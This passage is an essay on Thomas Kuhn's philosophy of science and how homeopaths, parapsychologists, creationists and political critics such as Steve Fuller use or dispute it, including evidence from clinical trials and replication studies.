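Some reviews favour homeopathy. *Randomised placebo-controlled trials of individualised homeopathic treatment* (Mathie, Lloyd and colleagues, 2014) pooled 22 trials and found that the odds of a good result were about one and a half times as high with the remedy as with placebo. Several of the researchers worked for homeopathic organisations, and they rated 20 of the 32 trials they examined as being at high risk of bias. *Efficacy of homoeopathic treatment* (Hamre, Glockmann and colleagues, 2023) reached a favourable conclusion from six earlier meta-analyses. However, Gerald Gartlehner and colleagues had reported in 2022 that about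 half of the published homeopathy trials had never been registered, and that these showed larger effects. The pooled benefit could therefore come largely from selective publication. Whoever is right, homeopaths who cite the favourable reviews have accepted that placebo-controlled trials are a fair test.

Acupuncture is harder to blind, because the acupuncturist usually knows whether the needling is genuine, but researchers can still individualise it. *Self-acupressure for patients with breast cancer experiencing aromatase inhibitor-associated musculoskeletal symptoms* describes a trial for joint pain caused by cancer drugs. Acupuncturists used set points and could add up to three more depending on where the patient hurt. After six weeks, the worst-pain score had fallen by 2.05 points with real acupuncture, 1.07 with sham acupuncture and 0.99 on a waiting list. Chinese medicine did fairly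 well in this trial, a test that Churchill feared. Results for other conditions are less encouraging. *The efficacy of acupuncture for tension-type headache* pooled two trials and found no difference in pain between real and sham needling (a standardised difference of −0.06, with a 95 percent interval from −0.43 to 0.32).

Acupuncturists can object that sham needles may have their own effects, which would make real acupuncture look weaker than it is. Tu, He and colleagues (2026) take this possibility seriously in *Is the location of the needling point in sham acupuncture*. This is an ordinary dispute over a control group, and researchers can study it by comparing different shams.

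Barry also reported that committed patients at the Royal London Homeopathic Hospital refused to risk being given a placebo, so trials recruit other people, who may respond differently. In the hay fever trial, 561 of the 950 people assessed declined to join. This limits how far the results generalise, though three quarters of those who did join expected homeopathy to work.

### What the therapies call themselves

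Alternative medicine as a whole probably has no paradigm. A definition from the US National Institutes of Health, which Borgerson quotes, covers all healing practices "other than those intrinsic to the politically dominant health system". That includes vitamins, chiropractic, yoga and reiki, whose practitioners share no solved problem on which they model their work. Coulter and Willis (2004), in *The rise and rise of complementary and alternative medicine*, also questioned how far these therapies form a unified paradigm. Chinese medicine has a better claim to a paradigm, at least in Kuhn's broad sense.

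Labels matter in this dispute because outsiders use them to judge how a therapy relates to medicine. *Making sense of "alternative", "complementary", "unconventional" and "integrative" medicine* (Ng, Boon and colleagues, 2016) analysed how highly cited articles used these terms, starting from the observation that calling Western biomedicine "conventional" puts everyone else in a separate category. Barry preferred "alternative" because "complementary" implies that the two systems are compatible. However, according to *Naturopathy, complementary and integrative medicine in medical education*, a position paper for medical teachers, official bodies have dropped "alternative", and in 2014 the US National Center for Complementary and Alternative Medicine replaced the word with "integrative" in its name.

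The position paper describes integrative medicine as coordinating all treatments on the basis of scientific evidence. A therapist who adopts that label has a better chance of a place in the hospital but gives up most of the argument that alternative medicine should be judged by separate standards. Ernst's term "so-called alternative medicine" is boundary-work by a critic of the field.

### Parapsychology in the laboratory

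Parapsychologists seldom ask for separate standards. J. B. Rhine ran card-guessing experiments at Duke University in the 1930s and analysed them statistically, and in 1969 the American Association for the Advancement of Science admitted the Parapsychological Association as an affiliate. Parapsychologists claimed to have found anomalies by ordinary methods, which is closer to the crisis argument.

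The sociologists Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch treated the dispute over parapsychology as a Kuhnian conflict that they could observe as it happened. *The Construction of the Paranormal* (1979) distinguishes the formal arena of science, made up of experiments, journals and conferences, from an informal one of gossip, publicity and fundraising. When parapsychologists tried to enter the formal arena, Collins and Pinch argued, their opponents kept them out partly with informal tactics, such as alleging fraud without evidence or declaring the phenomena impossible in advance. Collins and Pinch subtitled the paper "Nothing Unscientific is Happening" because they thought scientists normally settle disputes partly by such means.

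Collins and Pinch's book *Frames of Meaning* (1982) was about spoon-bending. After Uri Geller bent cutlery on British television in 1973, children began to claim the same power. Collins and the physicist Brian Pamplin tested six of them at the University of Bath. Observers behind a one-way mirror saw metal bend only by normal means, such as a child using both hands. A believer could still say that these children cheated but others did not, or that the power fails under suspicion. Collins and Pinch concluded that the orthodox and paranormal views were incommensurable and that experiments alone could not force anyone to choose between them.

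Critics of this relativism answer that an excuse can be possible and still be weak, and that each new excuse makes a claim less likely. The history of fraud allegations also favours the sceptics more than Collins and Pinch's account suggests. In 1955 George Price suggested in *Science* that the best telepathy results, including those of the British mathematician Samuel Soal, might be fraudulent. Price apologised in 1972. In 1978 Betty Markwick, a member of the Society for Psychical Research, showed that someone had manipulated Soal's data.

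The psychologist Ray Hyman made an objection that bears directly on Kuhn. Astronomers recognise an anomaly when a planet is not at the definite position their theory predicts. Parapsychologists have no such prediction. They infer a psychic effect whenever scores beat chance and they can find no ordinary explanation, but an unnoticed flaw in the experiment would produce the same result.

Parapsychology's main surviving evidence comes from ganzfeld experiments. A "receiver" relaxes with halved ping-pong balls over the eyes and noise in the ears while a "sender" elsewhere looks at a picture. The receiver tries to pick that picture out of four, so guessing should succeed 25 percent of the time. Daryl Bem and Charles Honorton reported a rate of about 32 percent in 1994. In 1999 Julie Milton and Richard Wiseman pooled 30 newer studies and found an average effect size of 0.013, which is practically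 zero. Lance Storm and colleagues pooled 29 later studies in 2010 and got 0.142. A 2021 analysis by Patrizio Tressoldi and Storm, covering work since 1974, put the effect at 0.088. Believers interpret these figures as a small, persistent effect, while sceptics argue that selective reporting and small flaws would produce the same results.

Bem's other claim did worse when other researchers tested it. In 2011 he reported nine experiments, with more than a thousand participants, in which future events seemed to influence present responses, with an average effect size of 0.22. Jeff Galak and colleagues repeated one type of experiment seven times, with 3,289 people in total, and found an effect size of 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In 2023 Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues published a much larger replication of another type, in which people guess which of two on-screen curtains will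 hide a picture before the computer chooses. Bem's participants had guessed correctly 53 percent of the time with erotic pictures, compared with 49.89 percent for Kekecs's 2,115 participants.

Arthur Reber and James Alcock argued in 2020 that such effects contradict physics, so any positive data must come from error. Collins and Pinch had described that tactic four decades earlier. The failed replications are a stronger argument, because anyone can weigh them without first settling what physics allows. Kekecs had also asked believers and sceptics to help design his study, and they agreed beforehand on what would count as success. People with incompatible views of the world shared a test, which is hard to explain if Collins and Pinch's conclusion is right. A believer can still say that the effect disappears in such studies, but that reply is less convincing from someone who agreed to the test.

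## Kuhn's reply to his admirers

Kuhn got a lot of letters from people who said that *Structure* had transformed their lives, asked him to help them start a revolution and enclosed book-length manuscripts. Students thanked him for telling them about paradigms, which they could now get rid of. "I've often said I'm much fonder of my critics than my fans," he told the science journalist John Horgan in a 1991 interview, which Horgan (2023) describes in *Thomas Kuhn's Skepticism Went Too Far*.

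Many critics and admirers took Kuhn to be saying that scientists choose between theories for no good reason. Critics faulted him for this, while admirers used it to attack science. When Skúli Sigurdsson (1990) interviewed him in 1989, Kuhn said that the talk of irrationality had astonished him. He thought that young readers in the 1960s had used the book as "a whip with which to beat the sciences".

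### What Kuhn denied

Imre Lakatos, a follower of Karl Popper, made the best-known version of the charge. Popper held that a theory is scientific only if observations could refute it. *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970) grew out of a July 1965 meeting in London, chaired by Popper, where Kuhn read a paper comparing their views. As Lakatos read Kuhn, a crisis is "a contagious panic", each paradigm contains its own standards, and no standards exist for comparing two paradigms. Lakatos concluded that, on this view, a scientific revolution is "a matter for mob psychology". People who make the separate-standards argument read Kuhn the same way but approve of the result.

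In an essay he finished in 1969 and published in the same volume, Kuhn categorically rejected the labels of irrationality, relativism and mob rule. He thought his actual point was fairly familiar. When two mathematicians disagree about a proof, they can go back over it line by line until one has to admit a mistake. Two scientists who disagree about a theory usually can't do this, because they disagree about the premises or how to apply them. They have to persuade each other, but they do it with reasons. Kuhn added that a mob abandons the values its members normally share, and that scientists who did so would soon have no science left. His example was Trofim Lysenko, whose false theory of heredity the Soviet state imposed on its biologists.

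In the 1969 postscript to *Structure*, Kuhn answered the charge of relativism by imagining the history of the sciences as an evolutionary tree. Given two theories from the same branch, he argued, a neutral observer should be able to tell which came later, because it would predict more accurately, deal with more specialised matters and solve more problems. He concluded that later theories are better for solving puzzles, which he said is "not a relativist's position". But he denied that they come closer to describing what really exists. He thought Einstein's mechanics improves on Newton's and Newton's on Aristotle's, but he saw no steady direction in what the theories say the world contains, because in some important respects he found general relativity closer to Aristotle than to Newton.

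Kuhn gave his fullest account of good reasons in a 1973 lecture, *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*. He listed five values that scientists use to judge a theory. A theory should be accurate, with consequences that agree with experiments and observations. It should be consistent with itself and with other accepted theories. It should have broad scope, explaining more than it was designed to. It should be simple, bringing order to facts that would otherwise look unconnected. And it should be fruitful, leading scientists to new findings.

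These values can conflict, and people can apply the same one differently, so reasonable astronomers could disagree about Copernicus's system. It was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the accepted explanations of why stones fall and how water pumps work required an earth that stood still. Which system was simpler depended on the question. Working out where a planet would be on a given night took about the same labour in either. But to explain the general pattern of the planets' movements, Copernicus needed one circle for each planet and Ptolemy needed two, and this mattered a great deal to Kepler and Galileo.

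Kuhn thought such disagreement was healthy because it spreads the profession's risk of backing the wrong theory. If all scientists gave up a theory at the same moment, nobody would be left to show that it could handle the apparent anomaly, as it usually can, and if none of them did, nobody would develop an alternative.

Some philosophers think this reply is too weak. In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, John Norton objects that people are free to choose their values, so calling the criteria "values" makes them sound optional. In *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, Howard Sankey objects that Kuhn gave the values no grounding in knowledge, whereas a realist can defend a scientific norm as a reliable way to reach the truth.

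Samir Okasha raised a problem based on a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved that no voting method can always combine voters' rankings of three or more candidates into one group ranking while meeting a few reasonable conditions. If each of Kuhn's values ranks theories as a voter ranks candidates, the values cannot determine a choice at all. Alexandru Marcoci and James Nguyen reply in *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* that the threat disappears if we take seriously what Kuhn said about the subjective side of theory choice. Whoever is right, these objections do little to help an outsider, who still has to show that his theory does well by some standard that scientists care about.

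Kuhn also had admirers in the universities, and he was harsher about them. Beginning in the 1970s, David Bloor, Barry Barnes and others in Edinburgh developed the strong programme, which explains true and false scientific beliefs by the same kinds of social causes. The philosopher Libor Benda notes that *Structure* is often credited with inspiring this kind of sociology. But in a 1990 address, *The Road Since Structure*, Kuhn listed the programme among the "excesses of post-modernist movements". In what he admitted was a parody, he said that scientists, as the programme describes them, work to "increase the dominance of the ruling elite".

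In November 1991 he went further in a Harvard lecture, *The Trouble with the Historical Philosophy of Science*. He called the programme's claims absurd and objected that they gave nature no part in shaping what scientists believe about it. Gerald Holton (2016), a physicist and historian who had known Kuhn since their student days, recalls in *Steve's Question and Tom's Last Lecture* that Kuhn thought the views of self-described "Kuhnians" were "damagingly mistaken". Kuhn was not entirely fair to the Edinburgh sociologists, who did not deny that nature affects belief.

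Kuhn proposed asking instead whether scientists should make a particular change in their beliefs. They can answer that by relying on the many beliefs that both sides share for the time being, even if they later give some of them up. They don't need a neutral position outside all beliefs. The believers and sceptics who helped Kekecs design his test of precognition relied on shared beliefs in much the same way.

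### Why astrology was not a science

Kuhn's own criterion for a science was a tradition of puzzle-solving. He proposed it in his 1965 paper, though he warned against looking for a sharp boundary. He chose astrology as his example to avoid quarrels about psychoanalysis.

Popper had said that astrologers escaped refutation by making vague predictions. Kuhn replied that many recorded astrological predictions had plainly failed, and that even the most convinced astrologers admitted this. They had sensible explanations for the failures. The positions of the stars and planets kept changing, the astronomical tables were imperfect, and few people knew the exact moment of their birth. Doctors and weather forecasters explain their failures in much the same way, and Kuhn saw nothing unscientific in such explanations.

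Kuhn cared whether practitioners could learn from a failed prediction how to improve their field. When an astronomer's prediction failed, he could check old observations, make new measurements or adjust the circles in his model, and astronomers did such work for more than a thousand years. When an astrologer's forecast failed, too many things could have gone wrong, and most of them were beyond his knowledge or control. He could explain the failure but could not use it to improve astrology. The same people often practised both, including Ptolemy, Tycho Brahe and Kepler, so the astrologers were not simply less able or less honest.

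Kuhn concluded that astrology was a craft, as medicine had been until about a century earlier. He argued that astrologers had rules to apply but no puzzles to solve, and that their craft could not have become a science "even if the stars had, in fact, controlled human destiny". A field can therefore fail Kuhn's test and still be right about something. An acupuncturist who relieves joint pain might be content to practise a craft.

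Critics pointed out that Kuhn's description of science also fits bank robbery. He answered by limiting it to fields that try to explain some range of natural phenomena in detail. In his 1969 reply, he gave four conditions that such a field must meet to be mature.

- Its practitioners make concrete predictions about some of the phenomena.
- For some interesting part of them, the predictions succeed consistently. Ptolemaic astronomers always predicted the positions of planets within known limits of error, while astrologers could seldom say in advance which of their forecasts would succeed.
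- A theory justifies the methods of prediction, explains why they succeed only so far, and suggests how to improve them.
- Improving them is difficult enough to challenge very talented people.

### What this does to the four arguments

Kuhn was willing to criticise a ruling theory, but he thought that discontent alone achieved little. He shared the physicist David Bohm's dissatisfaction with quantum theory, but expected Bohm to fail because he attended only to that dissatisfaction. Kuhn thought nobody was likely to resolve the theory's paradoxes before connecting them with a concrete technical puzzle in current physics. John Bell, whom Bohm's work had inspired, did something like this in 1964 when he derived a prediction that experimenters could test. People who use the crisis argument usually offer discontent without such a puzzle. Kuhn also wrote that people who judge that a theory can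 no longer support puzzle-solving are usually wrong.

The separate-standards argument is a little stronger. Kuhn held that members of a puzzle-solving group must share criteria for what counts as a solution, but he did not say that outsiders must set those criteria. A homeopath could refuse a doctor's test and still meet Kuhn's standard, provided that homeopaths had tests of their own and learned from failing them. But if homeopaths explain every failure as a wrong choice of remedy, and nobody can say why it was wrong, they are in the astrologer's position. A parapsychologist who says that the power disappears when a sceptic is watching is in the same position.

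Kuhn had some sympathy for the dissenters who make the resistance argument. He thought some scientists must adopt a new theory early, or nobody will develop it far enough to convince the others. But he added that the choices these early adopters make are "generally wrong", so on his view a dissenter is probably mistaken.

Kuhn's advice to young fields is nearly the opposite of the youth argument. He thought scientists in a mature field can put criticism aside most of the time because their theory gives them detailed guidance on what to work on. A field without such a theory should follow Popper's policy of constant criticism, which Kuhn considered "the very best available" in those circumstances. He also did not think a field could hurry to maturity. Feyerabend had reported that some social scientists hoped to improve their fields by first agreeing on fundamentals and then turning to puzzles.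 Kuhn answered that they were badly misreading him and that he had "no therapy" for turning such a field into a science.

### Did he bring it on himself?

In 1969 Kuhn wrote that his own rhetoric was partly responsible for the misunderstandings, and he told Horgan something similar. *Structure* compares scientists under a paradigm to the characters in Orwell's *1984*, and it calls the change to a new paradigm "a conversion experience that cannot be forced". When Kuhn once tried to explain in a seminar that truth and falsity are valid and even necessary ideas within a paradigm, the professor replied, "Look, you don't know how radical this book is."

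Horgan's best evidence against Kuhn is an exchange about AIDS. Horgan mentioned Peter Duesberg, a virologist who denied that HIV causes the disease, and said that Duesberg must be either right or wrong. Kuhn would not say which. He predicted that people would eventually see that Duesberg "was onto something", and that nobody would still believe either Duesberg's view or his opponents'. Kuhn was wrong, because the case that HIV causes AIDS was already strong in 1991 and has become stronger. Horgan calls Kuhn "the prophet of our post-truth era" and blames Duesberg's influence for many avoidable deaths.

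By his own principles, Kuhn could have said that Duesberg was wrong, or at least that specialists had good reason to think so. He had told Sigurdsson that people judge statements true or false within a system, and that they cannot reasonably discuss a claim if they think it could be both. Duesberg and the other virologists meant much the same things by "virus" and "infection", and they were arguing about evidence. The exchange therefore counts less against *Structure* than Horgan suggests. But it is hard to blame Kuhn's correspondents for mistaking an ordinary dispute over evidence for a clash of paradigms if Kuhn could make the same mistake.

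The filmmaker Errol Morris, who briefly studied under Kuhn in the 1970s and came to loathe him, thinks the disavowals make it impossible to hold Kuhn to one position. In 1969 Kuhn joked that there must be two Thomas Kuhns, one who wrote *Structure* and another who wrote the book of the same title that his critics kept quoting. In an essay reposted on Mark Ganzer's blog (2012), Morris replied that you can criticise one of them but not the other. He also quoted the philosopher Donald Davidson, who suspected that Kuhn's scientists are "only words apart" rather than living in different worlds.

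By 1990 Kuhn was close to agreeing with Davidson. *The Road Since Structure* describes incommensurability as a local failure of translation, and Kuhn admitted there that he had not always understood the idea properly. His example was "the cat sat on the mat". French words divide up floor coverings differently, so no single French sentence is true in exactly the same cases. Ptolemy's followers counted the sun and moon as planets but not the earth, so they had no way to express Copernicus's claim that planets travel around the sun. But a person can learn both vocabularies, as historians do, and understand both sides. Davidson might still call this a modest discovery, and it certainly gives no one grounds for exempting their claims from testing.

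Recent defenders put less weight on language. Lydia Patton, in *Kuhn, Pedagogy, and Practice*, argues that Kuhn was mainly explaining how scientists work, and that readers go wrong when they treat a paradigm as a theory rather than as a model achievement. In her imagined example, a scientist trained to think that a battery must contain fluid sees a stack of dry cells and says there are no batteries in the room. She can learn to use them by changing how she works, and people can compare the two ways of working. Patton was replying to Moti Mizrahi, who argues that Kuhn had no good argument for incommensurability at all. Neither position offers much support to someone who wants separate standards.

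The text of *Structure* supports Kuhn against both his admirers and Lakatos on whether scientists have good reasons for their choices. In the 1962 edition, Kuhn already discussed such reasons, denied that paradigms win through "some mystical aesthetic" and included the comparison to evolution. His later statement that he had never thought science irrational was therefore consistent with what he had originally written.

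Kuhn did not retreat on truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he first explicitly denied in the postscript that theories can be more or less close to the truth. A creationist can therefore fairly quote him against the claim that biology's success shows evolution to be true. But the same reasoning applies to every theory, including creation, and few creationists would accept that.

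A claimant can also use *Structure* to argue that today's idea of a good explanation may not last, since Kuhn held that no external standard shows whether a change in that idea is a gain or a loss. But in his examples, scientists changed their standards because they could not do without the new theory. Kuhn's account also allows people outside science to be rational. According to *Thomas Kuhn's Theory of Rationality*, a rational choice for him is one based on the values of a particular activity. Barry's homeopathic patients, who valued changes in their lives as well as relief from symptoms, might then have chosen rationally, but they would still not have been doing science.

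His most serious omission concerns the "relevant community" whose assent settles a dispute. A group with its own journal and institute can say its members are the relevant specialists. Kuhn would answer that they must also solve puzzles, but he admitted that he had not been looking for a rule to separate science from other pursuits when he wrote *Structure*. In 1969 he said that if he rewrote the book, he would begin with how scientific communities are structured, about which he thought there was very little information.

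## Kuhn's political critics: Structure as a defence of established science

During the student protests of the late 1960s, some Princeton undergraduates invited Kuhn to a seminar, where he kept telling them, "But I didn't say that!" One of his students explained that, given what they had in mind, *Structure* was "a profoundly conservative book". Gavroglu (2016), in *An Episode from the History of History and Philosophy of Science*, quotes the interview in which Kuhn told this story. Kuhn agreed with the student, saying he had been trying to explain how the most rigid and authoritarian disciplines could also be the most creative.

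Kuhn's political critics also think the book is conservative, and they fault him for it. On their reading, he gave established scientists a reason to ignore everyone else, so his argument works against the creationists and homeopaths who cite him. Steve Fuller made this case in *Thomas Kuhn: A Philosophical History for Our Times* (2000) and again in the shorter *Kuhn vs. Popper* (2003).

### Fuller's case

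In Kuhn's account, the members of a scientific community decide who may join it, what counts as good work and when to change course. Fuller compares this arrangement to the Mafia, a royal dynasty and a religious order. He thinks we would never accept it from a government, because a modern democracy makes politicians answer to people other than themselves.

Fuller also objects that Kuhn's scientists take rivals seriously only when their own theory is failing, even if they have heard the objections for generations. Leibniz and Berkeley, for example, objected to Newton's absolute space and time. In *Introduction to the Farsi Translation of Kuhn vs. Popper* (2023), Fuller argues that physicists demoted these critics to mere philosophers until Ernst Mach revived their objections in the 1880s, in a history of mechanics that Einstein read. But it isn't clear that this delayed physics by two centuries,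 since Leibniz and Berkeley had no rival theory that predicted the planets' motions better, and Einstein relied on later discoveries about light and electromagnetism. In *Kuhn and the Mystery of Constituting Thought, Word and Deed* (2023), Fuller grants that Kuhn thought science needs revolutions because there are limits to patching an old theory.

Kuhn's defence of dogma makes Fuller's reading more plausible. In "The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research", a paper he read at Oxford in 1961, Kuhn described scientific education as "a relatively dogmatic initiation" into a tradition that students are not equipped to evaluate. On his account, a scientist's failure to solve a puzzle is blamed on the scientist's lack of skill, not on the paradigm. Kuhn thought this attitude was productive because people who are sure what they will find keep struggling with their equipment and equations, and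 a result that still won't fit is then worth taking seriously. According to Reisch's *The Paranoid Style in American History of Science* (2012), the reaction at the conference led Kuhn to stop using the word "dogma".

Fuller traces these ideas to James Bryant Conant, a chemist who was president of Harvard from 1933 to 1953 and helped run the wartime atomic bomb project. After the war Conant set up courses in the history of science for students who would not become scientists, and Kuhn began his academic career as Conant's teaching assistant. Students read original scientific works from which the editors had cut most of the political and economic background. Conant expected some of these students to make policy one day, and the American government was starting to spend heavily on research. In Fuller's account, he reasoned that officials who recognised the ideas of Maxwell or Einstein in an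 expensive project would be more willing to pay for it and leave the scientists alone.

Fuller thinks *Structure* gives the same impression. Kuhn took nearly all his examples from before the 1920s, but his narrow specialists resemble the staff of the large, industrialised laboratories that came later. Readers may therefore conclude that scientists have always had to work this way to keep their independence. Reviewing Fuller's first book in *Practice makes... we are not sure* (2000), the science writer Jon Turney writes more bluntly that the aim of Conant's courses was "to pretend that the Manhattan Project changed nothing".

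### Popper's alternative

Fuller prefers Karl Popper, who held that scientists should always be trying to refute their own theories. On Popper's view, behaving scientifically depends on regularly putting one's basic beliefs to hard tests, not on being a professional, so an outsider may criticise scientists for breaking their own rules. Fuller compares this to elections, in which voters may keep the government they have but must consider the alternatives at fixed intervals, rather than waiting until it can no longer hide its mistakes. He also wants tests of a new theory to ignore the old theory's track record, as a referee ignores last season's results.

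The comparison with elections has a drawback that Fuller underrates. Astronomers waited sixty years for someone to reconcile the moon's motion with Newton's theory, and they were right to wait. If they had held an election halfway through, they might have rejected the theory too early. Fuller could answer that the voters would probably have kept the theory and would have had to explain why. But they would have kept it because of its track record, which is the evidence that Fuller wants them to ignore.

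Kuhn and Popper were also closer on dogma than Fuller's contrast suggests. In his reply to Kuhn, Popper granted that science needs some dogmatism, because scientists who give up a theory too easily never find out how strong it is. They disagreed about long periods of dogmatism across a whole profession, which Popper considered dangerous and Kuhn considered normal.

### Did the book grow out of the Cold War?

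People on both sides of this debate sometimes conflate the claims that *Structure* grew out of the Cold War, that Kuhn meant it to serve American interests in the Cold War, and that it has in fact protected science from criticism. The evidence for the first claim is good, at least in part. In the summer of 1947, Kuhn was reading Aristotle's physics for Conant's course when it struck him that Aristotle had been a very good physicist of a kind he had never imagined. Conant's foreword to Kuhn's first book, *The Copernican Revolution* (1957), mentioned the Cold War, although the book was about events four hundred years earlier. Kuhn dedicated *Structure* to Conant. Fuller, who read the minutes of the Harvard committee that refused Kuhn tenure, reports that its members thought Kuhn had done too little work independent of Conant.

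George Reisch, who studies American philosophy during the Cold War, argues that the period shaped Kuhn's theory as well as his career. *The Politics of Paradigms* (2019) traces paradigms, crises and revolutions to the worries about ideology's power over the mind that were widespread in McCarthy-era America. As part of this argument, Reisch's 2012 article compares the conversions Kuhn describes to brainwashing. During the Korean War, newspapers said that American prisoners who sided with their captors had been "brainwashed". In the 1962 film *The Manchurian Candidate*, captured soldiers on a stage in front of communist officers believe that they are at a ladies' garden club. Kuhn's converts likewise see something different when they look at the same objects as before. Reisch adds that nobody forces Kuhn's scientists to convert.

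Reisch argues that Kuhn's acknowledged sources don't fully explain this idea. The Polish physician Ludwik Fleck had described groups of scientists with a shared style of thought, but he thought their ideas changed continuously. Psychologists had studied sudden changes in what a person sees, but not in what a whole profession believes. Reisch thinks the talk of brainwashing made it plausible to Kuhn that many people could convert at about the same time.

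The link between brainwashing and Kuhn's paradigms is suggestive but hard to test. Reisch says that everyone in North America was surrounded by the idea of brainwashing, but hardly any of them developed a theory of paradigms. Kuhn's Aristotle experience also came three years before the Korean War, and religious conversion offered a much older model of the same kind of change.

The philosopher Brad Wray finds the Cold War studies often insightful but thinks they neglect the intellectual influences on Kuhn. In *Kuhn's Intellectual Path*, he points out that Kuhn did not appreciate the role of normal science until the mid-1950s, after Conant had left Harvard for a diplomatic post in Germany. His chapter *The Influence of James B. Conant* identifies five key elements of *Structure* that Kuhn did not get from Conant, including normal science and the paradigm. Fuller objects most strongly to these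 two ideas, so if Wray is right, the link to Conant is weakest where Fuller's argument most depends on it. Galison, in *Practice All the Way Down*, looks instead to Kuhn's work as a physicist, which included research on jamming enemy radar during the Second World War. Kuhn could have learned from this work what research under a paradigm is like without learning any politics from it.

Even if we knew exactly where Kuhn got his ideas, that would not settle whether they are true. If he was wrong about when chemists lost confidence in phlogiston, we can see that from their papers and letters, regardless of what Conant wanted.

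### Did Kuhn mean it to serve the Cold War?

One piece of evidence is the series in which *Structure* first appeared, the *International Encyclopedia of Unified Science*. Logical empiricists, philosophers who analysed science in terms of logic and observation, had started the series, and by the 1950s they led American philosophy of science. Fuller says that Conant recommended Kuhn to the editors, but Wray, relying on Kuhn's own recollection, says that the historian I. B. Cohen turned down the job and suggested Kuhn. The series was a poor place to promote an official philosophy because it was losing influence, and Kuhn worried that nobody would notice his book there. Still, the book's publication in the series shows that leading philosophers did not consider Kuhn an enemy.

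The letters between Kuhn and Conant are better evidence, and they mostly count against the claim that Kuhn intended to defend established science. When Conant read a draft in the spring of 1961, he liked the general approach but disliked the theory of paradigms. He warned that readers might think Kuhn used "paradigm" as "a magic verbal word to explain everything!" and complained that Kuhn treated scientists "far too much as a community with a single point of view". Kuhn replied that they had always been furthest apart on whether scientific knowledge accumulates, and wrote that Aristotle and Newton had been trying to do different jobs.

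Conant had political reasons to dislike Kuhn's theory. He told audiences in the 1950s that free countries advanced learning because their scholars could argue, while the Soviet bloc imposed a single philosophy. Kuhn was now telling him that every mature science depends on a single set of commitments. According to Reisch, Kuhn even called this shared structure "an ideology" in drafts from the mid and late 1950s. This counts against reading *Structure* as a defence of American science written for Conant. Conant partly came round, and in 1964 he called the book "brilliant", though without using the word "paradigm".

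Fuller wrote in 2000 that Kuhn simply took Conant's politics of science for granted. Reisch replies that Kuhn rejected central parts of Conant's picture and that the two influenced each other. He also admits that he has found no evidence that they discussed the political dangers of the time.

Fuller mainly accuses Kuhn of keeping quiet, not of plotting. In *Kuhn vs. Popper* he says it would be a mistake to think that Kuhn set out to hide his book's relevance to contemporary science. According to the publisher's summary of Fuller's earlier book, Kuhn helped to conceal the possible harms of new knowledge "deliberately or not". During the Vietnam War, Popper called for scientists to take a version of the Hippocratic Oath, and Lakatos complained that particle physics survived because its machines were useful to the military. Kuhn was more famous than either and said nothing. Critics can reasonably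 blame him for that, but he may simply have wanted to get on with his work.

### Has it protected science from criticism?

Among the general public, the book seems to have had nearly the opposite effect. Someone once told Kuhn that he and the radical philosopher Herbert Marcuse were the heroes of San Francisco State University. Gavroglu argues that the book sold so well partly because readers at the time had learned about the harm done by pesticides and thalidomide, and about scientists who planned weapons for Vietnam, and a book on scientific revolutions looked like support for their doubts. He calls this "at best" a plausibility argument, since nobody surveyed the buyers, but Kuhn's complaints about his admirers fit this explanation.

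Fuller is more concerned with universities. He says that philosophers now criticise creationists for ignoring evolutionary biology more readily than they criticise biologists for breaking the general rules of science. This may be true, but a simpler explanation is that the biologists have much better evidence. He is more persuasive about the social scientists who hoped their fields would mature if they settled the fundamentals first. Kuhn disowned their reading, but they got the idea from his book.

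The book is harder to blame for the way governments treat science. By Fuller's account, policymakers had let scientists largely govern themselves since the end of the Second World War, well before *Structure* appeared in 1962. Fuller also notes that physical scientists paid the book less attention than almost anyone else did. Turney thinks that Fuller exaggerates its influence and underestimates the benefits of specialisation. Wray reports in *The Impact of The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that scholars have cited *Structure* more than 135,000 times. With that many citations, it has probably had effects of both kinds.

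Jerome Ravetz used Kuhn's theory to criticise science. His *Scientific Knowledge and Its Social Problems* (1971) ended with a programme for a "critical science" allied with the ecology movement. Kuhn told Ravetz he didn't like the last hundred pages. In 1977, without Ravetz's knowledge, Kuhn advised the University of Pennsylvania not to hire him, saying that Ravetz had given up scholarship for politics.

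### Using Kuhn against Kuhn

Outsiders will not get Kuhn's personal endorsement. Fuller thinks Kuhn would probably have agreed with scientists who put dissent, such as the rejection of Darwin's theory, vaccines or human-caused climate change, down to ignorance or prejudice, because for Kuhn people can become scientists only through other scientists.

An outsider can accept Kuhn's description of science and reject his approval of it. Such an outsider could agree with Kuhn that scientists learn not to question their paradigm, agree with Popper that this is a fault, and conclude that someone else should question it. This is roughly what Fuller believes, and it helps to explain why he testified for the Dover school board. The argument is consistent, and it doesn't require the outsider to show that the ruling theory is in crisis.

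Outsiders have to meet Popper's standard too, so a critic who asks biologists to risk their theory has to say what would make him give up his own. The homeopathic doctors in the German hay fever trial accepted such a test, but the creationists who suggested that God created starlight in transit avoided one, because no observation could prove them wrong.

Fuller concedes that Popper, like Kuhn, expected scientists themselves to determine when a theory needs a rival. Fuller himself would like democratic governments to be able to close down fields that no longer deserve their money, but he leaves open how they would decide. He is also sympathetic to people he calls "Protscientists", who study the evidence on the internet and reach their own conclusions, much as early Protestants read the Bible without a priest. They would rather live, and sometimes die, by the science that makes sense to them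 than defer to experts they don't trust. That may be defensible for a homeopathic hay fever remedy, but a parent who refuses a measles vaccine is also choosing for the child and for other people's children.

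## Boundary-work: how scientists draw the border of science

Fuller's Protscientists want to judge science for themselves, but schools, courts and funders also have to decide whom to treat as a scientist. Philosophers had looked for a feature that all science has and nothing else has, such as Popper's openness to refutation. The American sociologist Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, pointed out that people outside philosophy already draw the line every day. Education officials put chemistry on the curriculum and leave out alchemy, and the National Science Foundation funds physicists but not psychics. Scientists have practical reasons to care where the line falls, because money and jobs depend on it.

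Gieryn therefore studied what scientists say about science when they address the public and politicians. He defined boundary-work as attributing selected characteristics to science, such as its methods or values, to build a social boundary that excludes some other activity. Science has many characteristics, so speakers can choose the ones that suit them. Gieryn used three historical cases to show how they choose.

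### Tyndall's two descriptions of science

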